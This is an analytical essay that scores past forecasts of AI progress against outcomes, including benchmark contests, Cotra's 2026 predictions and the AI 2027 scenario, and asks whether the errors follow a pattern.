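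| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the specialists' is 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

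The forecasters who answered AI Digest's survey about 2025 did better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems where a strong reference solution scores 1, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) described them as bullish because they expected AI to close most of the gap with the best human performance. Their forecast of 1.1 was close to the outcome of 1.13, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On SWE-bench Verified they expected 88 percent, but the best model scored 80.9 percent.

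In log-odds, the unit behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 7-point miss near the top of a scale can be as large as a 10-point miss in the middle. The SWE-bench forecast was 0.55 too high in this unit, the 2021 MMLU forecast was 0.45 too low, and the MATH forecast was 1.9 too low. Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified may also have lowered the 2025 score. If so, the forecasters misjudged the test more than the models.

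The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), questions the same kinds of people in repeated waves. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence as 2050. The question has an unusually clear resolution rule, which is that more than half of the panellists must agree that such a system exists. But nobody will be able to score the answers for a long time, and a good record on one-year benchmark questions wouldn't prove skill at 25-year ones.

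### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She put a 20 percent chance on less than about 15 hours and the same chance on more than about 40. The leading model then was Claude Opus 4.5, at just under five hours.

Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. She now guessed that models' time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on the sorts of software tasks in METR's suite, if METR could still measure horizons that long.

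In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. Against that figure, the January forecast looks excellent and the March one looks nearly four times too high. But METR had added new, harder tasks in between, and the figures suggest that the February and November horizons aren't on the same scale. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November implies a doubling time of about eight months, while METR's own estimate in the same update was 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from 12 hours in February to about 68 in November.

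On that older scale, the March guess becomes the more accurate of the two. It would be too high by less than one doubling, while the January median would be almost three times too low, with the outcome well above her 80th percentile. The 68-hour figure is only an extrapolation from a very uncertain measurement, though. The January forecast was about the number METR would report, and it was nearly right about that. The March guess was about a measurement that METR never made, so nobody can score it properly.

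In January, when the Epoch Capabilities Index stood at 154, her median forecast was 169. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, so progress was about a third faster than she expected.

Cotra also estimated the chances of ten achievements, at about 80 percent each for five and about 20 percent each for five harder ones. She graded these forecasts on 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

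| Field | Task at 80% | Status | Task at 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute video | Close | A short film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
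| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

It is unclear whether the journal paper forecast has come true, because AI had found publishable proofs, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper alone. If the journal paper and the visual novel both count as done, her Brier score depends on the party and the video. The score will be 0.10 if both happen by the end of the year, 0.16 if one does and 0.22 if neither does. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right would average 0.16 on questions like these.

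The Brier score does not reflect how early in the year AI completed a task. Cotra thought AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. She also pointed out that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The scenario *AI 2027* made enough dated predictions to be graded. In February 2026, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated that progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

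| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 percent depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the authors averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The result for coding time horizons is even less settled. Progress was 104 percent as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model, but 66 percent as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error.

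In November, Lifland and colleagues reported a five-month lead over the scenario. That lead covers only AI's contribution to the speed of research at one company, Anthropic, so it doesn't mean that everything had caught up since February.

Naam reached the opposite conclusion in the same month, finding that the scenario's time horizons were more than 110 times those in real work at OpenAI and Google. At METR's latest pace, that puts real progress about two years behind the scenario. METR times newcomers rather than experienced staff, and adjusting for this cuts the delay to 9 to 16 months.

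These verdicts can all be right, because each covers a different part of the scenario. Anyone quoting one should name the measure and mention that the scenario's own authors gave the two more favourable verdicts.

### Do the errors have a pattern?

Forecasters expected too little of benchmarks in the contests of 2021 and 2022, as did Cotra in forecasts for 2026. This fits the common view that forecasters underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's effects on the world, but the 2025 results don't support the first half of that view. Forecasters that year were about right on RE-Bench and too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August, when GPT-5 managed a little over two. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most published predictions about that year had overestimated progress, though it describes the newer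 predictions it collects as a convenience sample.

The second half of the view has less support, because forecasts of AI's effects on the world have erred in different directions. In AI Digest's survey, forecasters underestimated the leading AI companies' combined 2025 revenue by a factor of about two. The *AI 2027* scenario was close on revenue but overestimated how much AI would speed up software research.

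Forecast errors may vary by field. Levermore found that text generation and coding had advanced sooner than researchers expected in 2016, while game playing and robotics had advanced later. The largest misses since then have been in mathematics. In 2023 researchers thought AI would need 22 years to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and within three years AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions. Mathematics has many verifiable tasks, which suit reinforcement learning. Software repair does too, yet forecasters overestimated AI progress on SWE-bench Verified.

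The sample of contests and forecasts on benchmark scores is very small, about four rounds (2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026), and outcomes exceeded the forecasts in three of them. Four tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven 62.5 percent of the time. Counting every benchmark separately would enlarge the sample but add little information, because one advance, such as reasoning models, raises scores on many tests at once. The record is a reason to widen the range around a forecast, but it doesn't show whether to move the median up or down.
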